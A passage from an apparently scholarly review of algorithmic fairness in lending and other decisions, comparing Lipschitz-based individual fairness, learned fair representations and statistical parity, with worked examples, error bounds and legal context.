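The value of C, the factor by which the estimated distance d may differ from the true distance, is left open. If C is 2, a classifier that satisfies the condition under d can give two people at a true distance of 0.1 outcome probabilities that differ by up to 20 percentage points. The owner could prevent this by halving every estimate, but some estimates might then be a quarter of the true distance, and the vendor would lose useful distinctions. A bound on ratios is also very strict near zero. If two people are identical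 for the task, their estimated distance must be exactly 0 for any finite C.

Dwork and colleagues also wonder whether users could choose from a menu of metrics, each protecting certain attributes. Eva (2024) objects in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that someone optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that is insensitive to racial bias. A biased classifier could then count as fair under that metric.

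### Weights fitted to a loss

LFR sets its feature weights by minimizing a training loss, so Zemel and colleagues don't need a panel to decide who is similar. The loss has terms for parity, reconstruction and prediction, but none for whether two people deserve the same treatment. A missed payment gets a large weight if that reduces the total loss, whether or not anyone thinks missed payments should matter that much.

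The weights therefore depend on the owner's settings. If the owner raises A_z, which sets the importance of parity, two applicants may count as more similar even though nothing about them or the loan has changed. The weights also depend on which outcome the training data record. They partly reflect what predicted repayment if that outcome is repayment, but if it is approval by past loan officers, they partly reflect those officers' preferences, including any prejudice that the parity term doesn't counteract.

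Dwork and colleagues also suggest using machine learning for part of the metric. Eva raises two problems with this, and both apply to LFR. First, an algorithm that decides who is similar can itself be unfair, and checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, which would also need checking. Second, several models can predict equally well while using different features, so accuracy alone can't determine which metric is right.

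LFR partly solves the first problem, because its parity term is a fairness constraint that doesn't need a metric. Eva finds it convoluted to use one fairness standard to approve the metric for another, but this is less awkward for Zemel and colleagues, who wanted parity anyway. The second problem remains. Edwards and Storkey found that LFR is sensitive to its starting point, and nothing in its objective identifies one set of weights as the right measure of similarity.

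### How a proxy enters the metric

Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods, East and West. East is home to 90% of group S and 10% of group T, and everyone else lives in West. Credit scores have the same distribution in both groups and both neighbourhoods. The metric compares two people's scores and adds 0.5 if they live in different neighbourhoods.

Turning the distribution of S into that of T means moving 80% of the mass from East to West, a distance of 0.5, so the Earthmover distance is 0.4. A classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can therefore have a parity gap of up to 40 percentage points. One such classifier gives a loan to everyone in West and to a random half of the applicants in East. It accepts 55% of S and 95% of T, although the two groups have identical scores.

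Without the neighbourhood term, people with the same score are at distance 0 wherever they live. The Earthmover distance is then 0, so a classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition has no gap between the groups.

Several features with small weights can also act together as a proxy for group membership. Suppose the metric has ten features in place of the neighbourhood term, each adding 0.05 to the distance between two people who differ in it. If 90% of S and 10% of T have one value of each feature, and the features are independent within each group, each contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the Earthmover distance between S and T, and the total is again 0.4. A regulator who looked only for large weights would miss this proxy, but one who calculated the Earthmover distance would find it.

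The calculation can't determine whether the neighbourhood term belongs in the metric. A home insurer may have good reason to distinguish two neighbourhoods if one floods. A lender may find that an address predicts repayment because redlining made one neighbourhood poorer. The address is informative in both cases, so somebody has to judge which use is acceptable.

LFR can remove the neighbourhood's influence even if no one has recognised the neighbourhood as a proxy. If the groups share their feature weights, setting the neighbourhood's weight to zero removes the gap. The score can keep its weight because it has the same distribution in both groups. But if the neighbourhood helps to predict repayment and A_z is small, training may leave some weight on the neighbourhood. LFR's parity term also covers only the protected attribute that the owner names, whereas dropping the neighbourhood from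 a public metric prevents gaps between any two groups that differ only in where they live.

### What the consistency score misses

Zemel and colleagues' consistency score also depends on a metric. It is based on each person's nearest neighbours in the raw data, so every recorded feature affects which people count as neighbours. The units matter too, because if income is in dollars, a difference of $1,000 may outweigh any difference in missed payments unless someone rescales the features first.

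In the town with two neighbourhoods, a lender could accept everyone in West and refuse everyone in East. If each person's nearest neighbours in the data live in the same part of town, they all get the same decision and consistency is 1. Yet the lender accepts 10% of S and 90% of T. The rule would violate the Lipschitz condition even under the metric with the 0.5 neighbourhood term, because it treats people with the same score as differently as possible.

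Leaving the protected attribute out of the search for neighbours doesn't help, because address acts as a proxy for it. Searching by credit score alone helps because, if S and T are equal in size, half of each applicant's neighbours would on average live on the other side of town, and the consistency score would fall to about 0.5.

A constant classifier, such as one that predicts "no hospital" for everyone in the Heritage Health data, also gets a perfect consistency score, whatever features determine the neighbours. It satisfies parity as well, so low discrimination and high consistency together may only mean that a classifier makes few distinctions.

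### Asking human judges

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, shows how to build a metric from the answers of a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field, has no explicit biases and can recognise similarity without a formula for it. The arbiter answers comparisons, such as whether a is closer to b or to c, and numerical questions about how far apart two people are. Ilvento expects comparisons to be much easier to answer, so the method uses few numerical questions.

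It exploits the fact that underestimating distances is safe. Only an overestimate lets a classifier treat similar people too differently. Ilvento chooses one person r as a reference point and estimates every other distance from

$$d_r(x,y)=|d(r,x)-d(r,y)|$$

By the triangle inequality, this is never more than d(x, y). The arbiter's comparisons are enough to rank everyone by distance from r. The arbiter then gives the distances from r to the first and last people in the ranking. If those distances differ by more than a tolerance α, the method splits the ranking in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise, it assigns the first person's distance to everyone in that stretch.

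For 1,000 applicants and α = 0.05, this takes about 9,000 comparisons and at most about 250 numerical answers, instead of one for each of the 499,500 pairs. The rounding can make an estimate too large by at most 0.05.

One reference person isn't enough to tell everybody apart. If r has a credit score of 50, applicants with scores of 30 and 70 may be equally far from r, and the method then puts them at distance 0 from each other. Ilvento uses several reference people and takes the largest estimate for each pair. If everyone has at least 4% of the population within distance γ, Ilvento's bound shows that about 155 random reference people are enough, with 95% probability, to keep the underestimates within 6γ, apart from rounding. Ranking 1,000 applicants separately for each reference person would take about 1.4 million comparisons, though Ilvento stresses that the bounds are conservative.

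Ilvento's paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method on anyone. The main results assume a single arbiter or arbiters who always agree. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests using the smallest distance that any arbiter gives. Serious disagreements need discussion, because they may show that society has no shared view of similarity for the task. Ilvento leaves open who should choose the arbiters, and whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

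Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) surveyed people for *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*. COMPAS is a tool American judges use in bail decisions to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Wang and colleagues recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each participant saw 200 defendants from Florida, rated on a five-point scale how likely each was to commit another crime within two years, and said whether each should get bail.

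The participants took 71 minutes on average, or about 21 seconds per defendant. At that pace, an arbiter would need more than 50 hours to make the 9,000 comparisons in Ilvento's method with one reference person.

Wang and colleagues trained three standard metric-learning methods on the ratings of 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60, repeating this ten times. The learned metrics were only slightly better than the ordinary distance between defendants' features at predicting a defendant's rating from those of similar defendants, but clearly better at judging which of two defendants was more similar to a third.

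One of the methods also learned a metric from COMPAS's own scores. Depending on how different the scores had to be, the ordinary distance got 31% to 40% of such comparisons wrong, and the better version of the learned metric got 29% to 38% wrong. The improvement was 2 to 5 percentage points, about as large as the variation Wang and colleagues report, although they call it a large margin.

More fundamentally, nobody in the study judged similarity. The methods inferred it from risk ratings, and participants earned a bonus when their bail decisions matched who later reoffended. The task was therefore prediction, much as in LFR, except that people supplied the labels. Participants also disagreed widely about bail at the same perceived risk. They granted bail to 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%.

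### Learning a distance formula

Wang and colleagues learned Mahalanobis distances, which have the form

$$d_K(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}K(x-y)}$$

where K is a matrix that determines how much each feature, and each pair of features together, contributes to the distance. Mukherjee and colleagues published two methods for learning such distances in 2020. According to Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the data can be human feedback, hand-picked groups of similar people, or invented examples that should get the same treatment as real ones. If the people in each hand-picked group have similar finances but live in different neighbourhoods, a method that draws them together should give the neighbourhood little weight. The moral judgement is then in the choice of groups.

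Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, published in May, learn a Mahalanobis distance from comparisons alone. Experts answer questions of the form "is i more similar to j or to k?", and the method allows for mistakes. It assumes that an expert chooses j with probability

$$\Pr[\text{chooses } j]=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,d^2(i,j)-d^2(i,k)}}$$

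For instance, if the squared distances are 1 and 2, the expert chooses the nearer person 73% of the time. The algorithm makes a rough estimate of K, then improves it step by step to make the observed answers as likely as possible. Olson and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the number of people and steps grows.

In their experiments, the estimated metric quickly approached the true one. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated metric and measured their fairness under both metrics. In the five main tests, three of which used real data on employment, credit card defaults and diabetes, the two measurements differed by at most 0.6%.

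However, Olson and colleagues simulated all the answers from a "true" metric that they had generated at random. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover a metric of this form, but not that people have one in mind. The algorithm also had many answers to work with, about 840,000 comparisons for artificial data on 120 people.

Comparisons also leave the scale of the metric unsettled, because doubling every distance doesn't change who is closer to whom. In Olson and colleagues' model, the experts' error rate fixes the scale, but it doesn't determine how many percentage points of difference in treatment are acceptable. Their definition of fairness therefore multiplies the distance by a constant, which someone has to choose. In the lending example, this is the choice of whether low and high scorers are 0.1 or 1 apart. Ilvento asks a few numerical questions to settle the scale.

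A Mahalanobis distance can't represent every sensible judgement either. If engineering is coded as 1 and finance as 0, and membership of S as 1 and of T as 0, the talented people in the recruitment example are at (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the less talented at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the two talented types to be at distance 0 from each other, the distance must be 0 along the direction (1, 1). For the two less talented types, it must also be 0 along (1, −1). Every difference between people is a combination of these two directions, so all four types, talented and less talented, are at distance 0 from each other.

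The designer could fix this by adding a feature that combines field and group, but would have to know that the combination matters. LFR does not require this feature because it can weight engineering and finance differently for each group.

### iFair and pairwise fair representations

A Mahalanobis distance can be written as the ordinary distance between encoded people, so learning the metric amounts to learning an encoding. Lahoti and colleagues used this equivalence to combine the two approaches. Their first method, iFair, is designed to preserve distances computed from everything except the protected attributes. If the data include addresses, those distances still separate people in East from people in West. Deleting the protected attribute from the distance therefore has the same weakness as deleting it from a classifier's inputs.

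The pairwise fair representations method uses human judgements to correct the distances between people. Judges identify pairs of people who deserve the same treatment, such as two applicants with equal prospects from different neighbourhoods, and these pairs are then linked. The method looks for an encoding that places people close together if they are linked or if their original data are similar. A setting determines how much the links count. Nobody has to put a number on a distance or judge every pair, and the finished encoding can be applied to people whom nobody has judged.

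When it's hard to compare people across groups, Lahoti and colleagues link those who have the same rank within their own groups, so the top tenth of S is linked with the top tenth of T. Dwork and colleagues use the same reasoning when they propose adjusting the metric. These links also push towards parity. If all linked people had identical encodings, the two groups would have the same distribution of encodings, and any classifier that used them would satisfy parity. In the lending example, the links would match low scorers in S with high scorers in T for 80% of each group. That makes sense only if the scores misrepresent how the groups compare, a moral and factual claim the owner has to defend.

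### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher considers individual fairness a useful tool but denies that it defines fairness or deserves priority over other standards. One reason is that a decision-maker can treat similar people similarly and still treat them all badly. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and so does a risk tool that raises everyone's score by the same unjustified amount.

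Two reviewers suggested to Fleisher that these systems are wrong in some other way without being unfair. Fleisher answers that a rejected student could reasonably call the treatment unfair, and that a narrower meaning of "fair" would make the condition less relevant to ethical machine learning. A better reply seems to be that the Lipschitz condition may still be necessary for fairness, as Eva treats it, even if it isn't sufficient. The objection doesn't favour parity either, because universal rejection gives every group the same acceptance rate. LFR discourages universal rejection, but through its prediction term, which measures accuracy rather than fairness.

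Fleisher also worries about metrics built from human judgements, because people have biases they aren't aware of. Averaging many judgements removes random errors but not a shared bias. Suppose judges overestimate the distance between every member of S and every member of T by 0.1. If the groups are otherwise identical, this raises the largest possible parity gap from 0 to 10 percentage points, however many judges there are.

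Fleisher knew of no explicit discussion of implicit bias in this research, but Ilvento proposes a check for it. The owner asks arbiters whether a sensitive attribute should affect a particular judgement. If they say no, other arbiters judge the same case with that information removed or changed, and a different answer suggests bias. Ilvento acknowledges that this isn't a complete solution. Removing someone's sex from an application, for instance, may leave other clues to it. Fleisher recommends using group standards alongside a learned metric, because group standards can reveal biases that show up only in totals. Fleisher cites Dwork and colleagues and Zemel and colleagues as examples of combining the two.

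The objection most relevant to who sets the metric is that similarity presupposes moral judgements. Fleisher imagines two colleges that both want to admit students who will succeed. One learns from its past decisions to prefer white applicants, which predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and they have had less access to preparation. Its metric might treat a white applicant with a score of 1400 as similar to a Black applicant with 1250. Each college can satisfy the Lipschitz condition under some metric, but the condition doesn't determine which metric is fair.

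Dwork and colleagues largely accept this premise. They describe the metric as something society has to agree on, and note that their method works with any metric, right or wrong. The objection is therefore strong against calling the Lipschitz condition a definition of fairness, but much weaker against using it to enforce a judgement that a public body has already made and published. An owner who learns the weights with LFR still makes moral judgements when choosing which outcome to predict, which groups to protect and how much parity matters.

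Fleisher's remaining objection is that some values can't be measured on a common scale. An admissions officer might be unable to rank a gifted musician against a gifted mathematician, even if one of them had a slightly higher grade. If similarity depends on values like these, Fleisher argues, no single number can represent it. The owner could use a separate metric for each value and require the classifier to satisfy all of them. But two applicants with equal musical ability would then need identical treatment, however much they differed in mathematics.

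Because of the problems with the metric, Eva concludes that we should compare groups instead. The proposed standard, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. It needs no metric between individuals, but in the lending example it would require a gap of 80 points in average scores. It also misses some mistreatment of individuals, such as a lender swapping the scores of a good and a bad borrower within S, which wouldn't change the group's average. Eva concedes this and proposes to catch such cases by also comparing error rates, which requires data on who would have repaid.

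### What evidence would settle the matter

Some of this disagreement is empirical, because researchers can test whether informed people share a view of similarity that a metric can capture. A study could have two independent panels compare the same loan applicants, asking who deserves similar treatment, not who is likely to default. It would then build a metric from each panel's answers and calculate the Earthmover distance between S and T under each metric. If one panel's metric allowed a gap of 5 points and the other's allowed 40, a regulator couldn't claim to be using a metric that society agrees on. Hiding addresses from some panelists would show whether addresses were influencing their judgments as a proxy.

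The same judgements could test LFR. Its learned weights could stand in for a public metric if it consistently gave similar encodings to people whom the panels considered alike, including people from different groups, as long as those encodings didn't change substantially with the starting point or with A_z. Neither Wang and colleagues' risk ratings nor Olson and colleagues' simulated answers provide such a test.

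The two approaches also differ in what a rejected applicant can prove. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that notions of individual fairness should rest on comparisons, and that any violation should be demonstrable with finite evidence. With a public metric, comparing two people can be enough to show a violation. If their chances of a loan are 30% and 70% and the published distance between them is 0.1, the lender has violated the Lipschitz condition. LFR has no published distance, so an applicant making the same complaint would first have to argue that the two people were similar.

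## Whether to require parity when the groups differ, and what it costs

People who agree on a metric can still disagree about parity. In the lending example, 90% of T would repay but only 10% of S. The Lipschitz condition allows decisions to reflect that difference if the metric places low and high scorers far apart. LFR's parity term works against the difference whatever its source. Zemel and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may be directly correlated with group membership. In that case, an encoding that hides the group must also hide some of the information that predicts the outcome.

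### Real differences and recorded ones

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace the disagreement to assumptions that nobody can check directly. They separate the qualities a decision-maker would like to use, such as ability, from the available records, such as test scores. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records are accurate enough to preserve the distances between people. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real qualities, whatever the records show.

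If the records are accurate, the Lipschitz condition does what its designers intended. If recorded distances are always within 0.01 of the true ones, two applicants who are truly 0.1 apart can have chances of a loan that differ by at most 0.11. If the groups are really equal, parity is the natural requirement, since any gap in outcomes must come from the records or the decision rule. Friedler and colleagues cite research in which verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, worked differently for Black test-takers. That is a reason to doubt that a gap in scores reflects an equal gap in ability.

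Both assumptions can be wrong at once. Suppose S is 10 points behind T in ability but 20 points behind on the test. Parity removes all 20 points, which is 10 too many and unfair to T. A Lipschitz classifier that takes the test score as its metric can carry over all 20, which is unfair to S by the same amount. To make the right correction, the decision-maker needs to estimate how much of the test gap reflects a difference in ability.

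Friedler and colleagues place Dwork and colleagues' method under "what you see is what you get", and describe LFR as an attempt to bridge the two views. The first label fits only if the data owner computes the metric from the records without correcting them. Dwork and colleagues want the metric to reflect true similarity, and they let it use group membership to do so, as in the recruitment example. Friedler and colleagues accept that someone could supply the link between records and real qualities, but they don't expect this to be common.

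Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the important difference is between these views of the world, and that either view can lead to an individual or a group standard. An owner who thinks that members of S find it harder to get a given score can build that belief into a similarity metric. An owner who trusts the scores can choose a group standard that tolerates different outcomes, such as equal calibration. Under equal calibration, 70% of the people with a predicted 70% chance of repaying do repay, in both S and T.

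| View of the records | Individual standard | Group standard |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate for both groups | Lipschitz condition, with distances based on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Distorted against S | Lipschitz condition, with S's scores adjusted first | Statistical parity |

This explains much of the moral disagreement, but agreement about the records would only narrow the choice of method, because the standards in each row are not interchangeable. If an owner believes the scores are distorted and imposes parity, a lender can still pick the worst applicants from S. Adjusting the metric instead protects S's strongest applicants but may leave a parity gap. In the lending example, moving S up one score level leaves a gap of up to 10 points.

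### When parity is morally justified

Friedler and colleagues treat two beliefs as one assumption because both lead to the same mathematics. One is that groups are equal in ability today, and the other is that they were equal at birth but have grown apart since. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate the two by distinguishing "measurement bias", which makes the records differ more than people's abilities do, from "life's bias", which makes abilities differ more than people's potential at birth.

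They illustrate the distinction with Binns's example, in which women have worse repayment records than men. One possible reason is that lenders give men more time when a payment is late. That is measurement bias, since women who are equally good at repaying end up with worse records. Another possible reason is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. In that case the records are accurate, but life's bias has produced the difference.

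Parity looks appropriate in both situations if people should not suffer for things they are not responsible for. But some of life's bias may be just. Hertweck and colleagues mention the view that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and affects later test scores. Philosophers also disagree about natural talent. Luck egalitarians object to every inequality that people are not responsible for, while John Rawls accepted inequalities that come from talent if social class doesn't shape them and the institutions behind them benefit the worst off.

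These considerations suggest that parity should be required if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has separated them. Hertweck and colleagues then give a counterexample to each direction of this rule.

The counterexample to the first half involves a severe disease that begins before birth. All groups have the same underlying risk, but discrimination has forced mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children develop the disease. A therapy during pregnancy prevents it but gives the child a migraine about once a month. A perfect test identifies exactly the children who need the therapy. It selects more from the disadvantaged group, which violates parity, and the cause of the difference is plainly unjust. Still, nobody has reason to want a different decision, because moving towards parity would mean leaving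 a child who needs the therapy untreated or giving migraines to one who doesn't need it.

For the other half, Hertweck and colleagues imagine rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in the city and the other mostly in the suburbs, because of mild, innocent preferences about neighbours. A drone saves more people where the population is dense, so a system that maximises lives saved makes a city resident perhaps ten times as likely to survive as a suburban one. They think fairness calls for more equal chances here, although no injustice separated the groups. They admit this case is less robust and would accept a compromise between parity and the number of lives saved.

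Almost every applicant wants a loan, as everyone in a flood wants rescue, but a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it, as the therapy harms a healthy child. In the lending example, the lender already accepts all 10 good borrowers in S without a parity requirement, so every additional loan to S goes to someone who will default. Parity could still help S if the scores were wrong, or if wider lending later improved the group's prospects, but the example includes neither possibility. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the causes of a group difference are not enough to decide whether to require parity, and that we should also look at how the decisions distribute benefits and harms.

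### A lower bound on errors

When base rates differ, parity forces even a perfectly informed decision-maker to make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a simple lower bound on how many. Let p_S and p_T be the base rates, and let err_S and err_T be the share of each group about whom the classifier is wrong. If the classifier satisfies parity, then

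$$\mathrm{err}_S+\mathrm{err}_T\ \ge\ |p_S-p_T|$$

For the proof, let y be 1 if a person would repay and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ be 1 if that person gets a loan and 0 otherwise. The classifier is wrong when y and ŷ differ. If it accepts a share q_S of group S, then

$$\mathrm{err}_S=\mathbb{E}_S|y-\hat y|\ \ge\ |\mathbb{E}_S[y]-\mathbb{E}_S[\hat y]|=|p_S-q_S|$$

For example, a lender who accepts 90% of a group in which 10% would repay must be wrong about at least 80% of the group. The same inequality holds for T. Under parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate q, so their error rates add up to at least |p_S − q| + |p_T − q|. By the triangle inequality, this sum is at least |p_S − p_T|, which gives the bound.

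If the lender allows a parity gap of g, the same argument shows that the error rates must add up to at least |p_S − p_T| − g. The proof makes no assumption about the features, the training method or the amount of data, so a better encoding or a larger data set cannot bring the sum below this bound. If the data owner draws one LFR prototype per person and passes on only that prototype, the parity gap is at most L_z/2, so the error rates of any vendor's classifier must add up to at least |p_S − p_T| − L_z/2.

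### Errors in the lending example

In the lending example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.8 under parity. A group-aware lender can reach this minimum by accepting all 810 high scorers in T, all 10 in S and, by lottery, 80 of the 90 low scorers in S. Both groups then have a 90% acceptance rate, and the only errors are the 80 loans to low scorers. Fair affirmative action leads to the same expected result.

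A group-blind lender that sees only the score does worse. Parity forces it to give low and high scorers the same chance c of a loan. Its error rate is 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) in S and 0.1c + 0.9(1 − c) in T, and the two rates always add to 1. The lender makes the fewest errors by lending to everybody, which results in 180 bad loans.

| Rule | Loan rate, both groups | Error rate, S | Error rate, T | Sum | Errors per 1,000 applicants |
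|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware, best choice | 90% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Group-aware, equal error rates | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 400 |
| Group-aware, few loans | 10% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 720 |
| Group-blind, lend to everyone | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 180 |
| LFR with the very steep weight for S | 95% | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 132 |

The first three rules all attain the bound, but they make very different numbers of errors. Zhao and Gordon's sum weights the two groups equally, while the total number of errors depends on group size, and T is nine times as large as S. The sum also counts a bad loan and a missed good borrower as equally serious.

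If a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, the group-aware lender still prefers a 90% loan rate, although its 80 bad loans cost 480 units. The group-blind lender stops lending, because it would lose 1,080 units on bad loans by accepting everybody but forgo only 820 by refusing everybody. Once a bad loan costs more than nine times what a good one earns, the group-aware lender switches to lending to only 10% of each group, which means refusing 720 good borrowers in T. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) uses the established term "levelling down" for equality achieved by making some or all groups worse off. Parity allows this, and here the lender's costs alone would bring it about.

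Requiring equal error rates along with parity makes matters worse, because when base rates differ, a lender can meet both standards only by accepting good and bad borrowers at the same rate. Suppose the lender accepts a share a of the good borrowers in each group and a share b of the bad ones. Its loan rate in a group with base rate p is pa + (1 − p)b, so the difference between the two groups' loan rates is (p_T − p_S)(a − b). If the base rates differ, this is zero only when a = b. Bargh and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. In their mortgage example, the base rates are 33% and 10%, and the bank meets both standards by selecting 30% of the good and 30% of the bad applicants in each group, which is no better than choosing applicants at random.

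### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Zhao and Gordon's bound counts errors against recorded outcomes, so it is only as meaningful as those records. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) discusses predictions of reoffending where police are much more likely to arrest one group than another for the same crime. Arrest records then exaggerate the difference between the groups.

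Suppose 30% of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in S and only half of those in T. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 15%. A classifier that predicted reoffending perfectly would satisfy parity, but measured against the arrest records it would appear wrong about 15% of T, which is exactly the error the bound requires. Requiring parity doesn't reduce true accuracy here, and a classifier that matched the records better would make more real mistakes. LFR's prediction term would favor matching these flawed records, while its parity term would move predictions toward the equal true rates.

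### What parity cost on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon tested their results on the Adult data, where the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained a neural network alone, then against an adversary trained to predict gender from the network's encoding. They varied the weight placed on hiding gender.

| Weight on hiding gender | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Parity gap | Bound on the sum |
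|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 18.9 points | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 19.0 points | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 11.3 points | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 3.2 points | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 2.8 points | 0.169 |

The last column applies the approximate bound to each parity gap and is not in the published results. Errors rose as the gap fell, as Zhao and Gordon expected. But the ordinary network's error rates already added up to 0.275, more than the minimum of 0.197 that the bound sets at exact parity. The bound therefore rules out a near-perfect classifier at parity, but it doesn't prove that parity must make this network less accurate.

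Most of the gap could be closed with little added error. A weight of 5 reduced the gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 and raised the overall error by only 0.9 percentage points. The last increase in the weight added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by just 0.4 points. For comparison, predicting a low income for everybody gives exact parity and an error of about 24.6%. These figures come from one data set and one type of network, but they show why an owner should measure the error at several parity levels before choosing one.

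Zhao and Gordon also prove that a fair encoding can bring the groups' error rates closer together. The difference between those rates is at most the sum of three terms: the randomness in the outcomes, the distance between the groups' encodings, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. This bound is less useful when base rates differ, because the sum is never smaller than the difference in base rates. In the lending example, it would allow error rates 80 points apart. In the experiment, the difference between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 at the largest weight.

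### Whether the law allows group-aware rules

Reaching parity with 80 errors instead of 180 requires the lender to treat people with the same score differently because of their group, and discrimination law often forbids that. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination on its listed characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. It exempts some special-purpose programmes for disadvantaged people, but a commercial lender must run them on terms set by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Hertweck and colleagues note that vendors of hiring software nonetheless treat the 80 percent rule as a hard constraint, so these firms seek near-parity without using the most accurate way to reach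 it. In the European Union, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission does not extend to giving applicants from different groups different chances, which is a matter for equality law. The Race Equality Directive of 2000, for example, bans less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin but lets member states adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages. LFR with separate weights raises the same legal question as an openly group-aware rule, because the owner uses the attribute even though the vendor never sees it.

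### Accuracy-optimal parity and the Lipschitz condition

Reaching parity by changing a trained model's predictions as little as possible, measured by squared error, also conflicts with individual fairness. Xu and Strohmer prove this for numerical predictions, such as a student's future grade.

For a single score, the best adjustment is to find each person's percentile within their own group, look up the score at that percentile in both groups, and assign the average of the two scores, weighted by group size. Suppose the groups are equally large and T's scores have the same distribution as S's but five points higher. Everyone in S then gains 2.5 points and everyone in T loses 2.5. If a member of S and a member of T both started with 60, the first ends up with 62.5 and the second with 57.5.

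If the metric compares only the original scores, these two people are at distance 0, so the Lipschitz condition requires treating them identically. Multiplying all distances by a constant K doesn't relax this requirement, because K times 0 is still 0. Making only half the adjustment towards parity also violates the condition, because it gives the two people 61.25 and 58.75. Unless the original predictions already satisfied parity, the accuracy-optimal adjustment therefore violates every Lipschitz bound, and so does every optimal compromise between accuracy and parity.

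In their 2026 revision, Xu and Strohmer also consider random adjustments. If the noise averages to zero, the two people's average results still differ by as much as before. If both people get noise from the same distribution, their result distributions still differ, because one is a shifted copy of the other.

The theorem assumes that scores vary continuously within each group, so it doesn't directly cover the lending example, which has two score levels and yes-or-no decisions. It also assumes that the adjustment can handle every possible score from either group. The second assumption matters if all of S's scores lie below T's, because then no two current applicants from different groups have the same score, and the violation involves an applicant who might apply later.

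The most important assumption is that the metric ignores group membership. An owner who believes that a score of 60 in S means the same as 65 in T can instead set the distance between those two people to 0. Both then receive 62.5, and the conflict disappears. The theorem thus shows that parity at the lowest cost is incompatible with judging similarity by scores alone. Dwork and colleagues never required the metric to use only scores, though the owner would have to defend the five-point correction as a claim about the applicants.

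For owners who want to keep the metric, Xu and Strohmer propose a weaker condition. It requires people less than ε apart to receive results less than δ apart, where δ can be larger than ε. Identical people may get different results, as long as the difference is below δ. If L is the largest adjustment that anyone receives, the adjustments can widen the gap between two nearby people's results by at most 2L. The accuracy-optimal adjustment therefore meets the condition whenever 2L is at most δ − ε.

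In the five-point example, L is 2.5, so the owner must tolerate differences of about five points between identical people. If the owner tolerates only two, it can make 40% of the full adjustment, which leaves the groups' averages three points apart. The guarantee is looser when the groups differ in size. If S makes up only 10% of the population, its members gain 4.5 points and members of T lose 0.5. The formula then requires a tolerance of nine points, although identical people end up only five apart.

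Xu and Strohmer used the method to predict grades for 20,454 law students and crime rates for 1,994 American communities. The protected attribute was race for the students and, for the communities, whether more than 30% of residents were Black. When they set the tolerance δ − ε to 30%, 60% and 90% of 2L, the guarantee covered the first 30%, 60% and 90% of the path from the original predictions to parity. This follows from the formula, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but don't test it.

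For a linear model of the law students' grades, L was 0.959, so guaranteeing that full parity is compatible with individual fairness would need a tolerance of about 1.9 in the units of the predicted grade. For a neural network, L was about 1.25, requiring a tolerance of 2.5. However, Xu and Strohmer calculated L as an upper estimate of the largest adjustment, and most students' predicted grades may move far less. Counting how many similar students receive noticeably different predictions would better measure the practical conflict.

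### What an encoding loses when nothing changes

Jones and colleagues ask whether an encoding can hide group membership without making predictions worse. They call an encoding effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have kept, and harmless if it keeps everything that helps predict the outcome in the test data.

They divide a person's features into those that the outcome produces and those that come from group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the first kind might be the pixels that show the lesion, and the second the colour of the surrounding skin. They assume that an ordinary model, trained on enough data, keeps whatever helps it to predict and drops everything else. If such a model has kept group information, that information must have been useful in the training data. A fair encoding removes this information, which is harmless only if the information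 is useless in the test data. So if the two data sets follow the same distribution, no encoding can be both effective and harmless.

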